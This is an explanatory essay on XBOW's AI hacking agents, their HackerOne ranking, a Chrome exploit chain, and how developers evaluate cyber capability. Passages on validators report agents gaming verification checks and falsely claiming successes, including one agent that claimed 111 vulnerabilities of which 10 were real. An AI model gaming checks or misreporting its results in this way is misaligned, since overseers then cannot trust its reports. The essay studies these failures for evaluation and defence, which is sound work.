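# What XBOW Shows About AI Hacking Ability and the Balance Between Attackers and Defenders

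## What is XBOW, and how did it reach the top of a bug bounty ranking?

XBOW is an AI system that looks for security problems in web applications and proves they are real by breaking in. The company that sells it has the same name. Its founder, Oege de Moor, was a professor at Oxford before he started Semmle, whose tools search source code for security problems. He later created GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. *Introducing XBOW* (De Moor, 2024) presented the company in July 2024, with a team drawn from the Copilot project and from security and AI research. A year later, XBOW became the first AI system to lead a ranking on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report security problems.

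A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Companies hire specialists for penetration tests, which are authorized attacks meant to find vulnerabilities before criminals do. The tester has only an outsider's access in a black-box test and also has the source code in a white-box test. In *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, a podcast episode from XBOW investor Sequoia Capital, de Moor said that a penetration test typically costs around $18,000 and that customers order one or two a year, although their software changes far more often. XBOW's business is to automate these tests so that they can run continuously.

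A bug bounty program pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities in an organization's systems. HackerOne hosts such programs, along with vulnerability disclosure programs, which take reports but usually pay nothing. It scores participants by "reputation". Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, everyone starts with 100 points. A report earns 7 points once a program triages it (accepts it as valid, pending a fix) or resolves it, but HackerOne takes them back if the program later closes the report as anything other than resolved. A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the program's average payment. A report marked "informative", meaning the program sees no need to act on it, earns nothing. One marked "not applicable" loses the participant 5 points, and spam loses them 10. Because points accumulate, a participant can climb the ranking by sending many acceptable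 reports. HackerOne conceded in *Expanding Reputation* that the score "occasionally obscured quality over quantity", and introduced averages per report and per bounty alongside it.

### How the system works

Almost all public information about how XBOW works comes from its own staff. Nico Waisman, a former Semmle researcher, describes the HackerOne campaign in XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, published on 24 June 2025.

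XBOW first had to choose what to attack, because HackerOne's programs offered hundreds of thousands of possible targets, more than a startup could afford to test. It used language models to read each program's scope, the rules on what outsiders may test and how, and staff corrected the results by hand. This did not always work, and one program that did not allow automatic scanners expelled XBOW. The software then searched for more subdomains and scored each site on signals such as login forms, firewalls, the underlying technology and the number of reachable endpoints (addresses that accept requests).

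Large organizations often keep several near-identical copies of a site for testing, and a vulnerability in one copy probably exists in the rest. To avoid attacking them all, XBOW used SimHash, a technique that turns a page's content into a short fingerprint so that similar pages get similar fingerprints. It fingerprinted screenshots in much the same way, then grouped similar sites together.

*AI for Pentesting* (Ziegler, 2026) describes coordination agents that keep an overall map of each target and divide the testing among many short-lived agents. That account dates from April 2026, so details may have differed during the 2025 campaign. Without coordination, agents attack the same page repeatedly and neglect others. A single pass is also unreliable because a language model may answer the same question differently the second time, so XBOW now counts part of a target as covered only after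 at least four agents have examined it.

Each attacking agent gets one part of the site and one type of vulnerability to look for. XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys* describes how the agent works in a loop. The language model picks an action, such as a terminal command, a short Python script or one of XBOW's own tools. The scaffold (the software around the model) checks the action, runs it and returns the result, and the model picks again. After about 80 rounds, XBOW stops the agent and starts another. By then the agent has built up so many false assumptions that a fresh one works better, though longer runs do sometimes succeed. XBOW uses language models from outside suppliers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2025) and switches to better ones as they appear.

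### Why a validator is often ordinary code

An AI agent may be wrong when it reports a break-in, and a second language model is a poor judge of whether the report is true. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works at XBOW, explained why at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) uses an example from medicine. Suppose a test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test detects 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it also wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. Only about 1% of the positive results are correct. Vulnerabilities are rare too, so even a judge with 99% accuracy could approve far more false reports than real ones.

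XBOW therefore passes each finding to a validator, a separate component that requires evidence and checks it. Some validators use a language model, but many are ordinary code. For example, in cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to deliver the attacker's JavaScript to another visitor, whose browser runs it as if it were part of the site. To prove this vulnerability, the agent must provide a web address that triggers the script. The validator opens the address in a real browser, running without a screen, and checks that a pop-up with the right message appears on the target's own site.

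The browser matters because a script can show up in a page without running. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often reported success after only seeing its script in the text that the server sent back. But agents can also fool a browser check. Dolan-Gavitt lists three times that a model got past XBOW's validator. In one, the agent submitted a piece of JavaScript as the address, so the pop-up appeared without any vulnerability in the website. Lyu and colleagues gave an agent the source code and wide control of the test environment, and used a simple verifier that checked only whether a script had run. The agent claimed 111 vulnerabilities, of which 10 were real. Some of its tricks, such as editing the application's code, need server access that XBOW did not have on HackerOne, but tricks on the browser can work without it.

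XBOW checks other types of vulnerability differently. On software that it runs itself, it can hide a long random string where only an intruder could read it, and accept a finding only if the agent returns the string. On someone else's live site, it has to gather evidence from outside. For SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a site's database, the agent supplies one request that makes the database wait one second and another that makes it wait five, and the validator times both. Some vulnerabilities are harder to confirm this way. If one user can open another user's records, code cannot easily tell whether the site's owner meant to allow it. XBOW currently offers deterministic confirmation only for its established vulnerability types and labels the rest as previews.

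### From puzzles to live targets

XBOW first tested the system on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small application to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. By July 2024 it had solved 75% of 543 existing puzzles from training providers such as PortSwigger and PentesterLab. De Moor suspected that many of the answers were in the models' training data.

The company therefore commissioned 104 new challenges from penetration testing firms. Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, writes that it gave the firms a list of vulnerability types to cover and left the design to them. XBOW solved 85% of the challenges. De Moor (2024), in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, compared its 28-minute run with the results of five professionals who had 40 hours to solve as many as they could. Federico Muttis, the most senior, with over 20 years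 of experience, also solved 85%. The next best solved 59%, and the five together solved 87.5%.

The two times are not quite comparable. The human testers were allowed 40 hours, while 28 minutes is how long XBOW took to run, and it can attack many targets at once. The equal scores are better evidence, but they are of little use for judging difficult work, because Muttis beat XBOW on the hardest challenges and *Mako* (Narisetty and Kore, 2026) counts only 8 of the 104 with the hardest rating. Unlike a real site, every challenge was also guaranteed to contain a vulnerability and a flag that confirmed success.

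XBOW released the challenges publicly later in 2024, and they are now too easy to separate good systems from very good ones. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, with GPT-5.5 and no special security software. It solved 96 of the 104 challenges in each of two runs. Narisetty and Kore's system, Mako, solved all 104, though they created or improved about 50 of its tools during the same campaign. The public challenges may also have been in newer models' training data.

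XBOW next turned to open-source software, which it could run on its own machines and whose source code it could give to the agents. The team started with about 25 million entries on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and used popularity data and a language model to pick out realistic web applications. It then attacked each one 100 times for each of several vulnerability types. By August 2025, Dolan-Gavitt said, the team had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had a backlog of about 650 more. About 46% of those reported were the simplest kind of cross-site scripting, in which the script travels in a link. Finding the maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest part to automate.

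Open-source applications tend to be smaller than commercial ones, and outsiders asked how XBOW would do against live systems without the source code, which HackerOne's programs provided. On 24 June 2025 the company announced that it led HackerOne's US ranking, an opt-in list ordered by reputation. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reported that in early August, just before Black Hat, it took first place worldwide for the second quarter of 2025. The worldwide result covers those three months, not all-time standing. The US ranking was probably quarterly as well, since XBOW said in June that it had reached the top without a backlog of untriaged reports from previous quarters.

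Waisman also announced in the August post that the campaign was over and that XBOW would concentrate on testing customers' software before release. HackerOne later began to list AI-powered collectives separately from individual researchers, a change explained in its *Hacking in the Age of AI*. XBOW has since moved beyond web applications with an exploit for the Chrome browser.

### The June 2025 figures

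XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by the time of the US announcement. XBOW's breakdown of these reports by status adds up to 1,044, so the shares below are calculated from that total.

| Status | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12.5% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29.0% |
| New | 33 | 3.2% |
| Pending review | 125 | 12.0% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 19.9% |
| Informative | 209 | 20.0% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3.4% |

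In the same post XBOW wrote that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real, actionable problem, but its own numbers contradict this. Programs had resolved or triaged 433 reports, about 41%, and 158 were still waiting for a verdict. Among the 886 reports with a verdict, the accepted share was 49%. Including duplicates raises the share to 72%, which is reasonable because a duplicate usually describes a real vulnerability that someone else reported first or that the owner already knew about. Programs closed the remaining 28% as informative or not applicable. XBOW attributes many of the informative reports to program policies, such as rules that exclude vulnerabilities in third-party software. That is plausible, and it shows a limit of validators, which can establish that an exploit works but not whether the owner is interested in it.

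Most of the 303 triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programs that had acknowledged the problem but not resolved it. XBOW said around 45% of its findings were still awaiting resolution, which roughly matches the triaged, new and pending reports combined (461, or 44%).

XBOW also gave severity ratings for the preceding 90 days, which it said came from the program owners: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third of these reports were rated critical or high. But the ratings add up to 885, about twice the number of reports that programs had accepted in the whole campaign, so they can't all be for confirmed vulnerabilities. Even if every accepted report and every duplicate had a rating, more than 200 ratings would belong to reports that were undecided or closed as informative or not applicable. Some findings were certainly serious, including a previously unknown vulnerability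 in GlobalProtect, a remote-access product from Palo Alto Networks, that affected more than 2,000 hosts.

The company described XBOW as fully autonomous, needing no human input. That is true of how it searched for vulnerabilities and built exploits, but people worked on the steps before and after. Before an attack, staff curated the programs' scopes, decided which types of vulnerability to concentrate on and built the scoring that ranked the targets. Afterwards, XBOW's security team reviewed the findings before submission. De Moor similarly told CyberScoop that people were involved mainly at the start, to guide and prompt, and at the end, to validate. HackerOne's *Welcome, Hackbots* requires human experts to investigate and confirm an AI system's findings before they are submitted. Staff could also withdraw a report after submission, and they closed most of the "not applicable" reports themselves,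 which avoids the 5-point penalty under HackerOne's current rules. XBOW did not publish how many findings its reviewers held back, so the acceptance rates can only be read as the combined result of the system and its reviewers.

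## Did the ranking mark a jump in AI hacking ability?

XBOW's first place raised the question of whether AI could now hack as well as the best people. The ranking would show this only if it measured skill, the competitors worked under similar conditions, and the vulnerabilities were a fair sample of what good hackers find. It would mark a jump in 2025 only if AI had lacked this ability shortly before.

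### What first place measured

HackerOne's ranking rewards volume. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said that some participants earn a living from many small vulnerabilities, while others look for a few critical ones that pay more. He put XBOW in the first group, saying that it had found a great deal but that its score of around 17 pointed to low- to medium-severity vulnerabilities. That score must be an average on HackerOne's 1-to-50 impact scale rather than a reputation total, because XBOW's 433 accepted reports would have earned about 3,000 reputation points under the current rules. Prins said tools like XBOW "excel in volume", but not yet in business impact.

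The competitors also worked under different conditions. Several people told CyberScoop that it made little sense to compare a company's tool with individual hackers. HackerOne responded to such complaints by ranking companies such as XBOW separately from individuals. Prins explained that XBOW had several people and venture funding behind it. Many individual hackers also use AI, so AI was not the deciding difference.

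XBOW could also afford to lose money. De Moor said its bounties so far came to less than the cost of running the system, although many payments were still pending. XBOW gave each task a time budget, and engineers stepped in to improve the system when a task took more than 100 attempts. Someone living on bounties could not work at a loss for long, so some of XBOW's lead reflects what its investors were willing to spend.

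### Were the vulnerabilities too easy?

Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart, Electronic Arts and the US government, looked at the badges on XBOW's HackerOne profile. They were for data leaks, XML exposure, cross-site scripting, command injection and access control, all among the more basic things that automation can find. Koran called them "surface material" compared with in-depth campaigns, but didn't dismiss them.

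Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, said that the vulnerabilities such tools find vary widely in impact. They are all easy to test for and easy to confirm with a program. Language models do well on them because the models work well with firm instructions and clear feedback. Prins gave an example of a vulnerability outside this group, a loophole in a business process that lets someone do something its designers never intended. For instance, an online shop might refund the same order twice. Each request looks normal, so a tester has to understand what the shop is supposed to do before noticing that anything is wrong.

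De Moor disagreed with the criticism and said that XBOW would publish examples of more complex vulnerabilities in the following weeks. It could already point to the GlobalProtect vulnerability. But the critics were broadly right about the campaign as a whole. XBOW relied on validators, and its staff chose which types of vulnerability to focus on, so the results were bound to favor vulnerabilities that are simple to prove. The HackerOne profile is therefore poor evidence of the most difficult thing the system could do.

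Other evidence from the time suggests the limit was real. Dreadnode, which builds AI for offensive security, tested language models on 70 security challenges. Anthropic's Claude solved 43 of them, CyberScoop reported, and every model failed the two that take people longest.

### Better models after the campaign

XBOW ended its HackerOne campaign in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, so its later tests show how AI hacking ability changed after the ranking. In *GPT-5.5*, Ziegler (2026) compared three models by their miss rate, the share of known vulnerabilities that the system fails to find. XBOW ran its agents with each model against versions of open-source applications that had known vulnerabilities.

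The last column below gives the odds of discovery, which are the number of vulnerabilities found for each one missed.

| Model | Missed | Found | Odds of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 82% | 4.6 to 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 90% | 9 to 1 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the share of vulnerabilities found rose by half, and the odds of finding one rose sixfold. The odds are more informative because the share can't go above 100%, so even a large improvement looks small near the top. GPT-5.5 also did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. With the source code, GPT-5.5 did so well that Ziegler considered the test no longer useful.

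These figures come from a company that sells a product built on the models. The test contains only vulnerabilities that someone had already found, and some of them may have appeared in the newer models' training data. The figures therefore don't mean that XBOW now finds 90% of the vulnerabilities in any given application.

The pass rates XBOW published for models in 2025 can't just be subtracted from 100% and plotted with the miss rates. The tests used different challenges, and a pass rate often counts single attempts, while a miss rate depends on everything the system tries. If an agent finds a vulnerability in 40% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, four attempts will all fail only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). A pass rate of 40% and a miss rate of 13% could then describe the same ability. Joining the two series would make it look as if the models had improved when only the way of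 counting had changed.

### A critical vulnerability at Microsoft, but not in Windows

In March 2026, XBOW received credit for finding CVE-2026-21536, a critical vulnerability in a Microsoft product. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalog of vulnerabilities.) According to Krebs on Security (2026), Ben McCarthy of the security company Immersive called it one of the first vulnerabilities found by an AI agent to receive a CVE "attributed to the Windows operating system".

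The Windows part is wrong. Microsoft's own entry, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), lists the affected product as the Microsoft Devices Pricing Program, a service that runs only on Microsoft's side. Sophos' *March Patch Tuesday visits 15 product families* says the program is known mainly to companies that sell Microsoft's products, and that none of that month's critical vulnerabilities affected Windows. Microsoft had already fixed the problem, and Windows users didn't need to do anything.

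The vulnerability was still serious. The service accepted uploads of dangerous file types, which an attacker could use to run code on it over the internet without an account or any action by a user. Microsoft scored the vulnerability 9.8 out of 10. That partly answers Prins's objection about impact, but it is little evidence of how hard the vulnerability was to find. The score reflects how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be to carry out, so a simple attack scores higher than a difficult one. Unrestricted file upload is also a well-known type of vulnerability that a program can often confirm, which fits Ellis's description.

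In *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW*, Waisman (2026) writes that the system found this vulnerability and two critical ones in Bing on its own, without source code. Waisman calls them complex and says such findings take experienced researchers weeks. XBOW withheld the technical details at Microsoft's request, so outsiders can't check how complex the vulnerabilities were or how much its staff helped.

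### The Chrome exploit

The strongest evidence against the "surface material" objection came in August 2026, when XBOW built a full-chain exploit for Google's Chrome browser on Windows. A full-chain exploit combines vulnerabilities so that an attacker can use a web page to run programs on the visitor's computer.

Chrome runs a page's code inside two nested sandboxes. The inner sandbox limits which memory V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, can reach. The outer one uses the operating system to isolate the process that handles the page from the rest of the computer. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the chain crossed both. It used a vulnerability in V8, another in the code that reads animated WebP images and a third in Crashpad, Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside the outer sandbox. The attack only required someone to open a web page.

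XBOW reported the vulnerabilities to Google, which fixed all three and paid $250,000, the first full-chain reward under rules it introduced in April 2026. The amount alone doesn't show that the work was beyond human hackers, because Google paid a researcher known as Micky the same amount for a Chrome sandbox escape in 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*).

XBOW built the chain between 2 and 7 August with GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Dolan-Gavitt estimated that the model cost about $40,000 to use and wrote that, before language models, a team of four would have needed around six to nine months to build it.

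However, XBOW already had recent practice on Chrome before the six days. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. The two-month figure is probably the fairer comparison with the old estimate. It suggests that the work went three to four and a half times faster, though XBOW hasn't said how many people worked on that first chain.

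The $40,000 also covers only six days of model use, not salaries or the earlier months of work, so the reward doesn't prove that the project made a profit. Still, the reward was about six times the model charges for the winning attempt, whereas XBOW's bounties in 2025 did not cover its running costs.

### Who did what in the Chrome work

The headline of Antipov (2026), *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows*, says that XBOW's AI put together the Chrome and Windows exploit chain on its own. XBOW's account contradicts that. According to XBOW, the agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas, confirmed vulnerabilities and developed parts of the exploit. Its researchers chose the targets, gave the agents context, challenged their results, redirected searches and decided which parts to combine.

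People also designed the project. They ran separate searches for vulnerabilities and for ways through each sandbox, instead of asking one agent for a complete exploit, and prepared backups for the different parts. The Hacker News reported that when Google turned out to already know about one of the vulnerabilities, XBOW could replace it and keep the rest because the parts were interchangeable.

XBOW's press release calls this the first such award to an autonomous offensive security platform. But in the same release, published in Chinese as 蕃新聞's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), de Moor credits human ingenuity and decades of security experience combined with a powerful model. The release also says one researcher worked with the agents, and The Hacker News identifies that person as Dolan-Gavitt, who has years of experience in security research.

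A separate project suggests that browser experience, at least, matters less than it used to. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how three members of a security research team, working part-time, built a Chrome exploit chain in three months in 2026 with help from Gemini, Claude and Codex. The person who found the vulnerabilities had almost no background in browser research. The team earned $117,000 from Google and estimated that leading security firms would once have needed six months to a year of nearly full-time work. Its chain did not get as far as XBOW's because it ended in Chrome's graphics process, which still has restricted access to the computer.

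Calif also found that the models needed direction. The team left Claude to adapt part of the exploit from a developer's test program to the real browser. Claude tried many strategies without finding the missing idea, but solved the problem immediately after a hint of a few words. Claude and Codex needed very little guidance on other tasks, such as adjusting the exploit until it worked reliably.

### A sudden jump or a steep rise?

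The evidence fits a steep, continuing rise better than a sudden jump in 2025. XBOW had solved 85% of its own challenges in 2024, a year before it led the ranking. Its appearance at the top was sudden partly because it had only recently started competing. A ranking also exaggerates small changes, since a competitor that improves gradually can move from second place to first in a day.

The clearest gains came later. XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) describes "an enormous leap forward" in the first half of 2026, and the Chrome exploit followed that summer. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). There may have been smaller jumps in between. Ziegler found that GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by several times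 as much as a minor new version usually does.

The 2025 objection about difficulty has weakened the most, at least for AI working with experts, because the Chrome chain went well beyond surface-level bugs. Ellis's point about confirmation holds up better, since a browser exploit is hard to build but easy to check by seeing whether the program starts. None of this evidence settles Prins's point about loopholes in business processes, which require an understanding of what the software's owner intended.

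Better models probably explain most of the improvement since 2025. In Ziegler's comparison, changing the model inside XBOW's own system reduced the miss rate from 40% to 10%. The scaffold seems to have mattered more early on. De Moor told CyberScoop in 2025 that leading models had solved only about 16% of capture-the-flag challenges a year earlier, when XBOW's system was already solving most of those it tried. The challenges may not have been equally hard, but the gap is large. By 2026, OpenAI's Codex could solve nearly all of XBOW's public challenges without a security scaffold, though some of them may have been in its training data. XBOW calculated its Chrome costs from Codex logs, which suggests that much of the work did not depend on its commercial web-testing scaffold.

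We can't put a percentage on each contribution because nobody has repeated the HackerOne campaign or the Chrome project with the same model but without XBOW's scaffold or staff. People mostly worked before and after the attack in the HackerOne campaign, but they made decisions throughout the Chrome project. The Chrome exploit, XBOW's most difficult known exploit, is therefore weaker evidence of what its AI can do alone.

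## What do XBOW's results say about how developers test their models?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it rated the model about as good at hacking as its predecessor, o3. Eight days later, XBOW reported that GPT-5 had helped its agents break into nearly twice as many live targets as before. The gap matters because AI developers use tests like OpenAI's to decide which safeguards a model needs.

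### Why a safety policy needs a high estimate

Developers' safety policies contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI has to judge a model before release, but attackers can work with it for months afterwards, using their own tools and as many attempts as they can afford. OpenAI therefore needs to estimate the most the model can do, and a typical result from a quick test underestimates this.

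Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability in a test by using tools, prompts and scaffolds. A weak scaffold makes the model look less able than it is. For example, a model without a browser may have no way to check whether its exploit works, and one that is never restarted may work from a false assumption for the whole test.

Limits on computing have a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests that allow 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. The Institute keeps the limit to compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limit and the simple scaffold it uses understate what models can do.

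We therefore learn more when a model passes a test than when it fails, because a model that fails to break into a system may only have had poor support. This makes test results lower bounds on a model's ability. A result above a threshold proves that the model has crossed it, but a lower result leaves the question open unless the developer also knows roughly how much its tests miss.

### GPT-5 in two sets of tests

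OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two kinds of hacking test. On more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, the main reasoning version of GPT-5 did about as well as o3. The other test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks that take several steps. OpenAI gave the model a Linux computer with standard hacking tools, a goal and a login key, and ran each of five scenarios 30 times. GPT-5 solved none of the scenarios unaided, but with a rough plan as a hint, it occasionally solved two of the easier ones. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models were below the High threshold.

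There were already signs that these results depended on how OpenAI ran the tests. The smaller GPT-5 mini solved one scenario twice without hints, while the full GPT-5 never did. OpenAI thought this was probably because the full model usually made shorter attempts. Another OpenAI system, ChatGPT agent, had failed the same scenario in all 16 attempts of an earlier test, but solved it once when OpenAI allowed 30 attempts.

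XBOW put GPT-5 into its existing agents and compared it with its previous best setup, a mix of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The results below come from *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025).

| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on XBOW's internal challenges | 55% | 79% |
| Median steps to build an exploit | 24 | 17 |
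| False reports in tests for reading private files | 18% | 0% |
| Share of the other setup's vulnerabilities found in one run | 23% | 70% |

The higher pass rate means the odds of success roughly tripled, from 1.2 to 1 to 3.8 to 1. GPT-5 often put a long series of commands into a single step, so the fall in steps doesn't necessarily mean less work.

For the last row, XBOW compared the vulnerabilities its old setup had found with those from a single GPT-5 run. GPT-5 found 70% of what the old setup had found, while the old setup had found only 23% of what GPT-5 did. If both percentages come from the same two runs, the overlap is the same set of vulnerabilities each time, so GPT-5 found about three times as many (0.70 ÷ 0.23). XBOW doesn't say whether they do, so the real ratio may be different.

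XBOW also repeated its live demonstration from the previous week's Black Hat conference, on real targets from HackerOne. With GPT-5, the same agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time, though the runs were far shorter than a full penetration test. De Moor and Ziegler admit that GPT-5 sometimes got false cross-site scripting reports past the validator, but they don't say whether the totals include any.

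### Did XBOW contradict OpenAI?

XBOW kept its platform the same and changed the model, so the rise from 55% to 79% shows how much better GPT-5 was than Sonnet and Gemini inside XBOW. It doesn't measure how much the platform added, though De Moor and Ziegler credited the platform with unlocking GPT-5's ability. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 in its own setup and on other tasks. To measure the platform's contribution, someone would have to give both models the same challenges, with and without XBOW.

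Still, the two comparisons gave different results. OpenAI had found no lead for GPT-5 over o3. Inside XBOW, GPT-5's lead over o3 was probably at least as large as its lead over the mix of Sonnet and Gemini, because that mix had been XBOW's best engine and de Moor and Ziegler wrote that o3 had not helped them much.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI reported its results wrongly. It wrote in the system card that they were likely lower bounds, because better scaffolding could raise them substantially, and de Moor and Ziegler said they did not dispute OpenAI's assessment. The tasks were also different, and a system can be very good at testing web applications and still fail to take over a network. XBOW's agents look for a vulnerability in a web application and prove that it exists. In most of OpenAI's scenarios, the attacker had to continue after the first break-in, for example by stealing login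 details and using them to reach another computer.

A third assessment falls between the two. The security company Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and gave it 50 turns per challenge. According to the system card, GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It also solved several that o3 had failed to solve. So one of OpenAI's own testers had already seen an improvement that didn't show up in OpenAI's main tests.

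Irregular nevertheless judged that GPT-5 was not a dependable tool for attackers. The model sometimes identified the right approach but dismissed it as unlikely to work or pursued a simpler idea instead. This may help explain XBOW's result, because XBOW uses many short-lived agents and a validator, which can get good results from a model that succeeds only some of the time. No one has tested this explanation directly, but it fits all three sets of results.

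Irregular concluded that GPT-5 did not enable people to find and exploit "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", meaning ones that would be useful in a real attack. That is hard to reconcile with XBOW's evidence, because within days XBOW was using GPT-5 to break into companies' live systems. Some of those vulnerabilities may have been minor, but Irregular's conclusion was more reliable for GPT-5 in its own tests than for GPT-5 in any scaffold.

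OpenAI's decision not to rate GPT-5 as High for cybersecurity may still have been correct, since XBOW did not test attacks on whole networks. But its reasoning was weaker, because it used a lower bound on GPT-5's ability to decide that the model was below a threshold. In the same system card, OpenAI was more cautious about biology, where it treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence, partly to prepare for later models.

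### XBOW as an early tester of Mythos Preview

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited XBOW to help assess Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought was a significant advance, before the public could use it. XBOW assigned ten experts from different parts of the company. They tested the model both in Claude Code and in XBOW's own agents, because the scaffold could change the results.

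The main test used the same benchmarking system as XBOW's April comparison of GPT-5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, then the newest model available for comparison. When both models also had the source code, it missed 55% fewer. If Opus 4.6 missed 18% of vulnerabilities, as it did in April, Mythos Preview missed about 10% without the source code, roughly the same as GPT-5.5. Ziegler also found that Mythos Preview was closer to GPT-5.5 than to Opus 4.6.

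XBOW then took away either the source code or the live site. Models did worse without the live site than without the code, even though every vulnerability in the test could be found from the code alone. Reading code can suggest where a problem is, but an agent that can send requests also learns how the application responds and can correct its exploit. XBOW sells live testing, so this result favors its business, but it also means that a developer that tests safety only by having a model read code may underestimate what the model can do to a running system. Losing the live site hurt Mythos Preview less than other models, which fits Ziegler's view that reading code is its greatest strength.

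Mythos Preview's judgment was less impressive. It rejected false findings better than many earlier models, but it also rejected some real ones because the evidence did not formally meet its criteria. XBOW also asked models whether a script was safe to run without harming the target site. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. XBOW had tuned the prompts for Haiku, so Haiku's score isn't a fair comparison, but it illustrates how much elicitation can matter. Mythos Preview tended to apply the safety rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their intent.

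Mythos Preview was also expensive, at what Anthropic had said would be five times the cost of an Opus model. When XBOW compared models by estimated cost, it found that it could get more accuracy for less money by giving a different model more time. Ziegler concluded that running GPT-5.5 for as long as necessary was often better. An attacker with a fixed budget could do the same, so a test that gives every model the same number of attempts may not identify the model most useful to attackers.

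The evaluation shows that a developer wanted XBOW's help. Ziegler doesn't say how Anthropic used the findings, so it's unclear whether they changed any decision about safeguards or release.

### OpenAI moves from High to Critical

OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, six months after GPT-5. In August, it announced that Critical ability might be close. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model called Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out Critical ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It used test results more cautiously here than in 2025, acting before it had proof that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

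On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

- find zero-day vulnerabilities (ones that the software's maintainers don't know about) in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity and without human intervention
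- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, when given only a general goal

Some of the automated tests were less informative than their scores suggest. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may partly reflect what it remembered from training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process. In another test, on software resembling OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

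The strongest evidence came from long tests on real software. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but unlike XBOW's researchers in the Chrome project, they could not suggest ideas or research directions. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents and search the web. In 29 hours, it built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's sandbox. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took no more than 12 hours to find a way to gain full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

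Irregular's results were more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't rule out OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI gave Astra days and a large team of agents, and the companies may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI has good evidence that Astra can work without human direction, but weaker evidence that it can do so against "many" hardened systems, since the system card describes only one browser and one operating system in detail.

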